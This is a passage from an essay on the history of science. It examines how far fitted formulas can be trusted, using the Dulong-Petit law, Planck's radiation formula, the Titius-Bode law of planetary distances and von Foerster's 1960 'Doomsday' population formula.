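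When Einstein heard of this result, he said that Bohr's theory must be right. Others were less sure. Kragh (2010), in *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*, quotes the physicist James Jeans as saying in 1913 that the only justification for Bohr's assumptions was "the very weighty one of success". Fowler accepted the correction but pointed out that the theory had not explained the ordinary spectrum of helium, which comes from atoms with both electrons, and the theory never did explain it.

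Between 1925 and 1927 physicists replaced Bohr's theory with quantum mechanics, in which the electron does not follow an orbit. Balmer's formula and Bohr's expression for its constant survived because quantum mechanics gives hydrogen the same energies. So a partly false mechanism can yield a correct formula, and even a number that agrees with experiment to five digits. Because the spectrum depends only on differences in energy, the agreement was good evidence for Bohr's energies but very poor evidence for the orbits he had used to calculate them. Bohr noted that he could reach the same energies from somewhat different assumptions.

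### Warming a solid

The specific heat of a substance is the heat needed to warm one gram of it by one degree. In *Recherches sur quelques points importants de la Théorie de la Chaleur* (1819), the French researchers Petit and Dulong listed the specific heats of 13 elements. The largest value, for sulphur, was 6.5 times the smallest, for bismuth. But when they multiplied each specific heat by the element's atomic weight, the products differed by only about 4%. They concluded that the atoms of all elements have exactly the same capacity for heat. In modern terms, warming a mole of a solid element (about 6 × 10²³ atoms) by one degree takes about 25 joules, or 6 calories.

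This fit was less impressive than it looks. Chemists did not yet know how many atoms of each kind combine in a compound, so an atomic weight could be wrong by a factor such as 2 or 3. Petit and Dulong openly preferred the weights that made their law simplest. In *The strange case of Dr. Petit and Mr. Dulong*, Piazza compares their weights with those of Jacob Berzelius, the leading authority, and finds that they changed 12 of the 13, nearly always by a simple fraction. But nine of the changed values are close to modern ones, so the law was already a useful guide to atomic weights.

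The figures for cobalt and tellurium are harder to defend. In the table, cobalt's atomic weight is too low by a third and tellurium's by half, but the products of atomic weight and specific heat are about right, so the specific heats must be too high by just enough to compensate. The chemist Carmen Giunta concluded in 2002 that the two men had fabricated these figures. Piazza doubts it, because someone inventing data could have avoided trouble by using Berzelius's weights. That is a fair point about motive, but it does not explain why the errors cancel. The law's later standing rests on better evidence. Victor Regnault measured about 30 elements and found that the products stayed within 10% of one another while the atomic weights varied sevenfold.

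Some light elements did not obey the law. Klein (1965) reports in *Einstein, Specific Heats, and the Early Quantum Theory* that diamond's specific heat comes close to the expected value only above 1,000 °C, and at −50 °C is little more than a tenth of that value.

Nineteenth-century physicists could explain the law but not the exceptions. They took every vibration to have an average energy of kT, where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is a constant. An atom in a solid can vibrate in three directions, so N atoms hold 3NkT in total, and warming them by one degree takes 3Nk of energy. For a mole that is 25 joules, as observed. But the argument "proved too much", as Klein remarks, because it gives the same value for every solid at every temperature, including diamond.

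Einstein's solution, published in 1907, was that a vibration of frequency f can hold energy only in whole multiples of hf. Its average energy is then

hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1)

If kT is much larger than hf, the steps are too small to matter and the average is nearly kT, so the Dulong-Petit law holds. If kT is much smaller, hardly any atoms receive even one step of energy, and the solid absorbs very little heat. Diamond's atoms are light and tightly bound, so they vibrate fast and their steps are large. If we choose their frequency so that the formula gives a tenth of the Dulong-Petit value at −50 °C, it gives about 92% of that value at 1,000 °C.

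On Einstein's account, every solid, not only diamond, should lose its heat capacity if it gets cold enough, including the ones that seemed to obey the law. Walther Nernst's laboratory in Berlin soon measured this loss, although Nernst had planned the experiments to test a theorem of his own. He had provisionally assumed that every element would keep a heat capacity of 1.5 calories at absolute zero, but the measured values appeared to approach zero. Lead lost no more than 10% of its heat capacity between room temperature and the temperature of liquid air, and then almost half in the next 60 degrees of cooling.

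At the lowest temperatures the measured values stayed above Einstein's curve. He had given all the atoms in a solid the same frequency, and he knew this was probably too simple. Nernst and his student Frederick Lindemann found a formula in 1911 that fitted much better, but Einstein did not accept their explanation. In 1912 Peter Debye treated the vibrations as sound waves running through the whole solid, with frequencies from nearly zero up to a maximum. The slowest waves can still take up energy at low temperatures, so the heat capacity falls as T³, more gently than on Einstein's curve.

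### The radiation of hot bodies

Dulong and Petit also studied how hot bodies cool by radiation. They warned in 1817 that a formula made by adding terms until it fits is useful within the range of the data but almost always goes wrong outside it. They thought their own law of cooling was better, because they had based it on a theory of how bodies exchange heat. In this law, radiation grows by a factor of 1.0077 with each degree.

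Dulong and Petit's law was wrong, but it took about sixty years for anyone to find out. In 1879 Josef Stefan proposed that radiation grows as T⁴. If the two laws are scaled to give the same cooling rate for a body at 100 °C in surroundings at 0 °C, they differ by only 2% at 200 °C but by a factor of 25 at 1,200 °C. As Piazza explains, Stefan's law fitted Dulong and Petit's data hardly any better than their own did. Stefan needed measurements of a platinum wire at about 1,200 °C to show that his law was better.

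Stefan's law gives the total radiation. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula for how it is spread over wavelengths when the source is a black body, meaning one that absorbs all the radiation that falls on it:

E = Aλ⁻⁵ × e^(−c/λT)

Here E is the intensity at wavelength λ, and A and c are constants. Wien reached this formula by analogy with the speeds of molecules in a gas, and it agreed well with the measurements of the time. In 1899 Planck came to believe that he had derived the same formula from the theory of heat, and that it must hold wherever the laws of thermodynamics do (Carson 2011, *Steps to the Planck Function*).

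Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim were already finding that c was not constant. They needed 13,900 to fit their data at a wavelength of 1.2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and 16,400 at 5 micrometres. But Paschen still reported exact agreement with Wien's formula.

Rubens and Kurlbaum (1901), in *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies*, settled the matter with experiments done in 1900. They bounced the radiation repeatedly off crystals that strongly reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths, until almost only that band was left. Fluorspar isolated wavelengths of 24.0 and 31.6 micrometres, and rock salt isolated 51.2. The experiments reached values of λT three times as large as anyone had reached with a spectroscope. The table shows some of the rock salt results as instrument deflections in millimetres. Radiation from surroundings at 20 °C counts as zero,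 and all the formulas are scaled to match the observation at 1,000 °C.

| Temperature (°C) | Observed | Wien | Lummer-Jahnke | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 | −20.6 | −107.5 | −24.5 | −21.9 |
| 250 | 31.0 | 63.5 | 31 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 96 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| 1,000 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 1,500 | 196.8 | 147.5 | 198 | 200 |

Wien's formula fails badly because, with this scaling, it limits the deflection to 194 even at infinite temperature, and the instrument had already reached 194 at 1,474 °C.

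Planck's column comes from a new formula, which Planck (1900), in *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, presented on 19 October:

E = Aλ⁻⁵ / (e^(c/λT) − 1)

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only by the −1. When λT is small, the exponential is huge and the −1 makes no difference. When λT is large, the intensity grows in proportion to T, as the experiments required. Planck had found the formula by trying different expressions for the entropy (a measure of disorder) of a vibrating charge. He chose one that was nearly as simple as the expression behind Wien's law and that reduced to it at low energies. He did not yet have a physical reason for it.

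Planck's formula was not the only one that fitted the data. Lummer and Eugen Jahnke had proposed another, with an arbitrary-looking exponent of 1.3, which fitted the rock salt results slightly better than Planck's above room temperature, though worse in extreme cold. Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler.

Eight weeks later, on 14 December, Planck (1900), in *On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum*, gave a derivation. He divided the energy of a group of vibrating charges into equal pieces of size hf and counted the ways of sharing them out. For P pieces and N charges there are

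(N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!)

ways, where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to that one. Entropy is k times the logarithm of this count. The average energy that follows is the expression Einstein later applied to solids, and it leads to the October formula.

Planck already knew the formula he wanted to derive, so deriving it was only weak evidence for his theory. The constants in it provided better evidence. He obtained h and k from radiation measurements and used k to calculate the charge of the electron as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. The modern value is 4.80 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the other estimates he quoted were 1.29 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Einstein later used the same h in his theory of solids, and Bohr used it in his model of hydrogen.

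Planck's formula also shows where Wien's holds. The two agree to within 1% when λT is below about 3,100, with λ in micrometres and T in kelvins. For a body at 1,500 K, this covers wavelengths up to about 2 micrometres. Planck's 1899 derivation of Wien's formula had included no such limit, just as the older explanation of the Dulong-Petit law had not allowed for diamond. In both cases, only measurements over a wider range showed that something was wrong, and the new explanation also showed where the old law stops working.

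## Why did the Titius-Bode law predict two discoveries and then fail?

The Titius-Bode law is a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. Like Balmer's formula for hydrogen, it began as a pattern in a short list of numbers and later matched objects its author did not know about. Physicists eventually derived Balmer's formula, but nobody has derived the Titius-Bode law, and its prediction for Neptune's distance was badly wrong.

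The German astronomer Johann Titius published the rule in 1766, in a note to his translation of a book by the naturalist Charles Bonnet. Johann Bode, a better-known astronomer, popularized it from 1772. The rule gives distances in astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the Earth's distance from the Sun:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The measured distances in this table come from the University of Oregon's *Titius-Bode Relation*. A plus sign means the predicted distance is larger than the measured one.

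| Body | n | Rule (AU) | Measured (AU) | Rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | −∞ | 0.4 | 0.387 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.723 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0% |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.524 | +5% |
| Asteroids (Ceres) | 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0% |
| Jupiter | 4 | 5.2 | 5.203 | 0% |
| Saturn | 5 | 10.0 | 9.554 | +5% |
| Uranus | 6 | 19.6 | 19.22 | +2% |
| Neptune | 7 | 38.8 | 30.11 | +29% |
| Pluto | 8 | 77.2 | 39.54 | +95% |

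Titius knew only the six planets from Mercury to Saturn, and the rule comes within about 5% of all their distances from the Sun, but only by treating Mercury as an exception. Continuing the sequence inward from Venus would give Mercury n = −1 and put it at 0.55 AU, more than 40% too far out. The rule instead drops the doubling term for Mercury, which amounts to setting n to minus infinity. Hayes and Tremaine (1998), in *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws*, remark that the only reason for this choice is that it fits better. The choice also implies an endless series of orbits between Mercury and Venus, at 0.55 AU, 0.475 AU and so on, all of them empty.

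The rule also needed a gap at n = 3, between Mars (n = 2) and Jupiter (n = 4), because nobody knew of any object there in 1766. Three adjustable numbers, an exception and a gap gave the rule a lot of freedom to fit six distances.

### Uranus, Ceres and Neptune

In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, the first planet beyond Saturn. Its distance from the Sun is 19.2 AU, close to the 19.6 AU that the rule gives for n = 6. Astronomers then took the rule seriously enough to search the gap between Mars and Jupiter. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at the 2.8 AU that the rule gives for n = 3. Titius had used neither body to make the rule, so both distances were novel predictions.

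*Exoplanet predictions based on the generalized Titius–Bode relation* (Bovaird and Lineweaver, 2013) credits the rule with a role in finding Neptune too. Le Verrier and Adams used the rule for their starting guess at the distance of the planet that was disturbing Uranus. Their calculations pointed to roughly the right part of the sky, but Neptune turned out to be 30.1 AU from the Sun instead of the 38.8 AU predicted by the rule. Pluto, at 39.5 AU, is close to the distance the rule predicts for Neptune and about half the distance it predicts for Pluto.

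Later astronomers kept the rule in a looser form. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius–Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (Krommydas and Scardigli, 2025) uses a modern version that drops the 0.4 and the exception for Mercury and makes each distance a fixed multiple of the one before. For the Solar System, with Ceres and Pluto included, the best-fitting multiple is 1.711. This reduces Neptune's error to 11%, but it puts Mars 20% too far out and Uranus 18% too close in, so it loses the accuracy that first drew attention to the rule.

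### What the two successes were worth

It was reasonable to become more confident in the rule after the discovery of Uranus in 1781, because a formula can be tuned to fit known planets but not one that nobody has found. Still, a successful prediction supports a formula only to the extent that the prediction would probably have failed if the formula were wrong.

Much cruder ideas would have predicted Ceres and Uranus just as well. An astronomer who believed only that the planets are spaced by roughly equal ratios could have put a missing body midway between Mars and Jupiter on a logarithmic scale, at √(1.524 × 5.203) = 2.82 AU. If the same astronomer had noticed that each outer planet is about twice as far from the Sun as the one before, doubling Saturn's distance would have given 19.1 AU for Uranus, which is slightly more accurate than the rule's 19.6. The two discoveries therefore supported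 a rough regularity in the spacing but hardly tested the formula itself.

The gap was also a weak test of the rule. The rule had survived for 35 years with that place empty, and would presumably have lasted longer. Hayes and Tremaine point out that the whole asteroid belt, which eventually filled the gap, has far less mass than any planet, so it is not clear that it should count as one. If an empty place and a body of any size are both acceptable, it is hard to see what could have counted as a failure.

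Balmer's novel predictions were much more demanding than those of the Titius-Bode law. His formula gave the wavelengths of five ultraviolet lines to within 0.07%, and a vague idea about regular spacing would have been far less accurate.

### Random planetary systems

Hayes and Tremaine asked how well the rule would fit planets placed at random, as long as they were not too close together to stay in stable orbits. They measured closeness with the Hill radius, which is roughly the distance within which a planet's own gravity wins out over the Sun's. For a planet of mass M at distance r from a Sun of mass M☉, it is

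r × (M / 3M☉)^(1/3)

This is about 1% of the Earth's distance from the Sun and about 7% of Jupiter's.

Hayes and Tremaine had a computer draw nine random distances between 0.2 and 50 AU, evenly on a logarithmic scale, and sort them. If any two neighbours were too close, it discarded the whole set and started again. They tried nine spacing limits, from none to eight times the sum of the neighbours' Hill radii, and collected 4,096 systems for each. With the strictest limit, only about one set in 2,820 passed. They then fitted every system with a general form of the Titius-Bode law, a + b × cⁱ, choosing a, b and c by least squares on the logarithms of the distances.

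There is a simple reason to expect a good fit. Suppose each planet keeps other planets out of a zone around its orbit, and the zone extends a fixed fraction V of the planet's distance on either side. If the zones of two neighbours just touch, then

r₁(1 + V) = r₂(1 − V)

r₂/r₁ = (1 + V)/(1 − V)

The ratio is the same for every pair, so tightly packed planets form an exact geometric progression, while looser packing adds scatter. With V = 0.26, for example, each tightly packed planet is 1.7 times as far out as the one before it.

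When Hayes and Tremaine set no spacing limit, the real Solar System's misfit was three to six times smaller than the average random system's. This advantage disappeared as the limit became stricter. When they allowed no gap, between 15% and 70% of the random systems fitted better than the real one, depending on the spacing limit and on how many planets they ignored.

Hayes and Tremaine allowed randomly generated planetary systems the same kinds of exceptions that astronomers had allowed the real one. Each fit could include one gap and leave out up to three planets. The real system fits best with a gap after Mars and without Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and its misfit is then 10 to 30 times smaller than the random average. In most of these comparisons, though, at least 4% of the random systems fitted even better. Hayes and Tremaine attribute the real system's remaining advantage to the exceptions,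 which astronomers had designed to suit it. A different planetary system would have suggested different exceptions.

The rule does best when the asteroid belt is counted as a planet and no exceptions are allowed. The Solar System then fits the rule better than 90% to 98% of the random systems do. That would be fairly impressive if someone had decided in advance to count the belt, but its good fit was one of the reasons for counting it.

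Hayes and Tremaine concluded that the law means only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced. They used simple spacing limits instead of following the orbits over time. They noted that planets like ours may need to be at least 13 Hill radii apart to stay stable for a billion years, and guessed that following the orbits in a proper simulation would produce even more regular systems.

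### How unlikely is the pattern?

Other researchers have tried to estimate the chance of a coincidence, and their results differ widely. In 1969 the statistician I. J. Good compared the law with planets placed uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale, and found that the evidence favoured a real law by a factor of 300 to 700. Two years later Bradley Efron repeated the calculation with a different alternative, in which the gaps between neighbouring planets always grow with distance from the Sun, and the factor fell to 1.6. Efron was unimpressed by the whole exercise, which he described as "fitting a three-parameter curve of uncertain form to ten points with three exceptions".

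Hayes and Tremaine objected that Efron's alternative has no physical basis, and they were right that it builds in much of what the law is supposed to explain. But their own alternative, which includes stability limits, does not support Good's number either. In a 1997 preprint of their study, *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, they calculated factors of at most about 5, or up to 8 with the asteroid belt included.

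The astronomer Stanley Dermott also considered whether the law could have arisen by chance. The terms of a geometric progression are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Dermott's test measures how far each body is from its predicted position, as a fraction of that spacing, and then counts the random systems with a smaller average or maximum deviation. He applied it only to the five moons of Uranus then known, and the law's statistical support looked poor.

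Pletser (2017), in *Non-randomness of exponential distance relation in the planetary system*, applied the test to ten bodies from Mercury to Pluto, including the asteroid belt. They missed their predicted positions by 0.21 of a step on average and by 0.375 at most. About 2% of his random systems had a smaller average miss, and fewer than 1% had a smaller largest miss. These probabilities are about a tenth of Dermott's. Yet the fit is loose, since a body placed at random between two predicted positions would miss the nearer one by 0.25 of a step on average. The real system is unusual because ten consecutive predicted positions have exactly one body each, provided the asteroid belt counts as one body.

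*On the Significance of the Titius-Bode Law* (Lynch, 2003) explains why the estimates differ so much. Lynch compared the real orbits with large numbers of random ones and found that the estimated chance of a coincidence is sensitive to which random orbits are allowed. He concluded that nobody can say for certain whether laws of this type are significant. According to Pletser, Luboš Neslušan followed up in 2004 and put the chance at 0.3% with no physical restrictions. Adding the plausible restriction that orbits can't be relatively close together raised the estimate tenfold, to 3%. General methods for comparing fitted curves also depend on such assumptions.

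### Pletser's reply to the charge of randomness

Pletser was answering Lecar (1973), who had suggested in a short and influential note, *Bode's Law*, that random numbers would produce the planets' nearly constant spacing ratio if neighbours could not be too close together. As evidence, Lecar used planetary systems from a 1970 computer simulation by Stephen Dole, in which small seeds grew by sweeping up gas and dust. He plotted seven of the simulated systems next to the real one and invited readers to identify it.

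Pletser's criticism of this evidence is convincing. Dole ran 200 simulations and published pictures of 20, and Lecar chose seven of the most regular. Almost any ten numbers sorted into increasing order look fairly straight on such a plot, so comparing such plots by eye proves very little.

Pletser's own experiment is less convincing, because the spacing ratio depends mainly on the range of the random numbers. He generated 1,000 systems with each of three types of random number, using Dole's limit on how close two planets can be. The average spacing ratios were 1.34, 1.38 and 1.45, well below the real 1.71, and he concluded that a minimum distance between neighbours cannot be the whole explanation. But ten numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 typically run from about 0.09 to 0.91, a tenfold range, which nine steps of 1.29 will cover. Pluto is about a hundred times as far from the Sun as Mercury,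 so the nine steps between them have to be larger on average. Hayes and Tremaine noticed the same effect in their own systems, where the choice of range pushed the ratio towards 2.

This problem affects his evidence about the quality of the fit less. The real system's distances have a correlation of 0.9967 with a perfect geometric progression, and only 3% to 5% of his random systems got above 0.995, which is weak evidence of extra regularity.

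### Planets of other stars

For two centuries, astronomers could test the law on only one planetary system and a few families of moons. Then NASA's Kepler space telescope found hundreds of systems with several planets by detecting the slight dimming of stars as planets passed in front of them.

Bovaird and Lineweaver fitted the modern version of the rule to 68 systems with at least four known planets. They used orbital periods instead of distances, which doesn't change the form of the rule because, by Kepler's third law, equal ratios of distance mean equal ratios of period. They identified 31 systems, or parts of systems, that probably had no undiscovered planets, and 29 of these fitted about as well as the Solar System or better. However, they had chosen the 31 because the planets were already so close together that another one between them would probably be unstable, and such tight packing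 should itself make the spacing regular.

They then used the rule to predict 141 new planets. If a system fitted poorly, they inserted hypothetical planets and kept the arrangement that improved the fit most per planet added. They also predicted one planet beyond the outermost known planet in every system. They tested the method by removing known bodies from the Solar System. The method restored Uranus and the asteroid belt, the two famous successes, but across all possible pairs of missing bodies it recovered the true system only 38% of the time.

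Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched Kepler data for 97 planets that the law predicted in 56 systems. They found five near the predicted periods. They also found a sixth planet that the law had not predicted, which made its system fit the law much worse.

Many of the 97 predicted planets could exist and still escape detection, because they are too small or because their tilted orbits never pass in front of the star. Huang and Bakos allowed for both and still expected about 15 detections, or about 10 if small planets are more common than they had first assumed, but only five were found. Huang and Bakos also compared the ratios between the orbital periods of neighbouring planets. Systems with inserted planets had far more ratios near 3:2 than systems that had needed no insertions, and the probability of so large a difference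 by chance was 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This is the stronger objection, because it does not depend on how many of the predicted planets were detectable.

The five successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a planet can fall inside a predicted window by chance. In the system KOI-719, Bovaird and Lineweaver predicted planets between the known ones at periods of 6.2, 14 and 20 days, with margins of 0.6, 2 and 2 days. Huang and Bakos found a planet at 15.8 days, inside the 14-day window. But the three windows together cover 28% of the range between the innermost and outermost known planets on a logarithmic scale, so a planet placed at random on that scale would have had a 28% chance of falling in one of them.

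Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014) replied in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions* that a 5% success rate was consistent with all the predicted planets existing. They estimated that a standard search would detect only about 24% of planets as small as the new ones, even if all of them crossed in front of their stars, and noted that nobody knew how common planets smaller than the Earth are. Both points are fair. But the paper also argued that, since the rule had predicted the asteroid belt, it seems to have no lower limit on the mass of the objects it can predict. If so, an unsuccessful search can never count against the rule. The paper went on to predict 228 more planets.

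Krommydas and Scardigli instead tested how well the rule fits known planets in the Solar System and 31 other systems, each with at least five planets around a single star. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the logarithms of the orbital periods lie exactly on a straight line. R² was at least 0.95 in 25 of the 32 systems and averaged 0.966. In 4,000 random systems, it averaged 0.905.

The difference is real, but the random systems were a weak comparison. Krommydas and Scardigli drew the periods uniformly between 0 and 1, which crowds them together at the long end of a logarithmic scale, and they set no minimum spacing. Their result rules out planets scattered in that way, but it cannot distinguish a special law of distances from the ordinary fact that planets too close together do not last. They also cite Hayes and Tremaine's result as evidence of a physical mechanism, which it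 is, but the mechanism is only the need for enough space between planets.

Comparing the Titius-Bode rule's status with that of Balmer's formula before Bohr, as some have done, overstates the rule's standing. Balmer's formula gives the same wavelengths for hydrogen everywhere with one constant, while the modern Titius-Bode rule needs two new numbers for every star.

### Why planets keep their distance

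More detailed simulations support Hayes and Tremaine's guess that stability produces regular spacing. In *Intra-system uniformity*, Lammers, Hadden and Murray (2023) simulated 100 systems, each starting with ten planets at random, crowded spacings, for a billion orbits of the innermost planet. Planets that were too close together collided and merged, leaving an average of 4.7 per system, and the survivors were more evenly spaced. The correlation between one spacing and the next was 0.39, compared with 0.42 in real systems. *Spacing of Kepler Planets* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion from observations. In many of the systems Kepler observed, the planets are only just far enough apart to be stable, as one would expect if more crowded systems had already broken up.

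However, a correlation of 0.4 is far from a precise formula, since one spacing then accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the next. Spacing in the Solar System is similarly uneven. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (Pletser, 2026) lists the ratios between neighbouring distances. With Ceres included, they run from 1.38 for Venus and Earth to 2.01 for Saturn and Uranus. Among Saturn's moons, the ratios stay between 1.2 and 1.4 from Mimas out to Rhea, then jump to 2.3 between Rhea and Titan. Pletser treats the jump as a gap and prefers to average only the ratios out to Rhea.

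Pletser still thinks the average spacing may preserve information about how the planets formed, because he calculates that tides and drag from the early gas cloud would hardly have changed it. His calculation assumes that the planets have always been in their present order. In some simulations of the early Solar System, Neptune starts out closer to the Sun than Uranus and the two change places. If that happened, they formed at different distances from the ones they have today, and a formula that fits today's distances need not reflect how the planets formed. The planets would still have had to end up far enough apart for their orbits to be stable, but that requirement does not explain the 0.4, the 0.3 or the exact doubling.

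## Why did a population law that fitted two thousand years fail by 2026?

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a formula for world population. It fitted estimates back to the time of Christ and predicted an infinite population late in 2026. Unlike Titius with his rule for planetary distances, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his two co-authors at the University of Illinois had a reason for choosing their curve. World population stayed close to the curve for more than thirty years after publication, then fell far below it.

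### A reason for the curve

If N is the number of people and a is the growth rate per person (births minus deaths), then population grows at the rate

dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, N grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a shrink as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the result is an S-shaped curve that levels off. This curve works well for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

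Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form a larger coalition against nature, with better technology and safer lives, so a should rise with N. In the simplest case it rises in proportion, a = a₀N, which gives

dN/dt = a₀N²

d(1/N)/dt = −a₀

So 1/N falls in a straight line, which makes N a hyperbola, infinite on a definite date. The authors allowed a slightly more general form, N = K/τᵏ, where τ is the number of years remaining until that date, and fitted it by least squares to 24 population estimates covering about 100 generations. They found

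N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

with the infinity at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was 7%. Friday 13 November was simply a convenient date near the middle of that range, and it was also von Foerster's birthday.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the years remaining halve, which makes each doubling faster than the last. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the years remaining, but its equation gives 0.50.) Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the doubling time at about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

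The idea about coalitions only weakly supported this particular curve. The paper contains no measurement of cooperation, and its exponent came from the fit. A different exponent would have suited the argument just as well, much as Kepler's rule about densities could have explained almost any third law.

### How good was the fit?

The estimates came from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, and those for the distant past were rough reconstructions. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the fit with current estimates and found that the hyperbola holds only from about 1700 to 2000, rather than for two thousand years. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, which gives about 190 million people in AD 1, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million. By the 1690s the two curves agree to within about 2%.

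Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He shows that population and the carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to each other from 1700 to 2000. This pattern fits his explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because any two quantities that climb steeply over the same period will look related.

The data also fit a range of dates, because a larger exponent can offset a later date. Yakovenko cites an earlier study by Johansen and Sornette that fitted data up to 2000 with the infinity set at 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the formula, suggests that even 2100 fits reasonably well with an exponent of 1.17. The 5.5-year margin on the 2026 date covers scatter in the data, assuming the curve is right, but not the possibility that growth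 would stop following it.

### The record after 1960

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The milestones up to 2011 come from a 2018 university lecture at RPI, *modeling hyperexponential growth*, and the 2023 figure comes from Yakovenko. The last two columns give the average yearly growth since the row above.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
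|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | +7% | | |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 4 | +9% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 1988 | 4.8 | 5 | +5% | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 | −10% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 | −40% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.06 | −83% | 11.6% | 1.2% |

At first there were more people than the formula predicted. For 1975 it gives 3.6 billion, and the real number was about 4 billion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). For three decades the formula did better than a rival prediction from 1960, shown in the RPI lecture, that population would level off around 1980. The public health expert Harold Dorn had joked in 1962 that the formula's forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability".

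The historian Alan MacEachern writes in *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The formula and the real population were then within about 2% of each other, so the date when population fell behind depends on whose population figures one uses.

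The failure showed in the growth rate several years before it showed in the total. Between 1976 and 1988 population grew by 1.9% a year, when the formula required 2.2%. Umpleby's title was still right about the number of people in 1987 because the population's lead over the curve from the 1960s had not yet run out.

On the predicted date, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that world population had passed 8 billion. If it had grown by a little under 1% a year since 2023, it was about 8.3 billion by then.

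### Only 4 percent beyond the data?

Von Foerster and colleagues considered whether they were extrapolating too far. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They wrote that they were in an even better position because they had to go only 4% beyond their last observation. That figure is about right, since their data ended in 1958 and 69 more years is 3.5% of 1958.

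The law is a power law in the years remaining until 2026, so the length of an extrapolation is better measured by the factor by which those years shrink than by calendar years. Over the whole data set, the years remaining fell from 2,027 to 69, a factor of about 29. Another factor of 29 leads to the middle of 2024, with 2.3 years left. By this measure, the extrapolation was then already as long as the data, and the predicted infinite population was still infinitely far away, because no number of halvings reduces 2.3 to zero. The original graph had logarithmic axes, on which zero years remaining cannot appear.

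The law assumes that growth depends on the number of people, not on the date. The data included no population above about 2.9 billion. By 1999 the population was twice that, so the formula was being used to predict growth at a size where nobody had ever observed it.

The 4% figure does make sense for the narrower question of when 1/N would reach zero if the trend continued. On a graph of 1/N against time, the points lie near a straight line that had covered 97% of the way to zero by 1958, so extending it was reasonable. Yakovenko, with six more decades of data, puts the crossing at 2030, only three years later than the original estimate. That estimate located the crossing quite well, but it was no evidence of whether population would keep to the line until then.

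Basic biology already known in 1960 was enough to show that the formula could not hold until 2026. Critics at the time pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. Birth rates set a tighter limit. Even in the most fertile countries, they have rarely gone much above 50 a year per 1,000 people. With no deaths at all, that allows growth of 5% a year, which the formula passes in about 2007.

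### Why growth slowed

The formula contains only the difference between births and deaths, so it does not show which of the two is changing. Much of the acceleration before 1960 came from falling death rates. Medicine, sanitation and food production had improved quickly, while birth rates in many countries stayed high. This kind of acceleration has to end, because a death rate cannot fall below zero. Once most children survived, growth could keep accelerating only if birth rates rose.

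World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and then fell. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

A reader had told von Foerster something similar within weeks of publication. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026) found in von Foerster's papers a letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. She was describing unwanted pregnancies among people she knew, and she identified what the formula left out. Its growth rate depended only on the number of people, so it could not account for better birth control or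 a change in how many children people wanted.

Yakovenko offers a more general reason for the slowdown. On the hyperbola, the time scale of growth shrinks in proportion to the years remaining. He argues that the pattern should break down when this time scale approaches a human lifespan, just as the regularities of turbulent flow break down at scales small enough for viscosity to matter. When the law was published in 1960, 67 years remained, so growth was already near that limit. This is a sensible way to estimate where such a law stops holding, though Yakovenko proposed it long after the law had failed.

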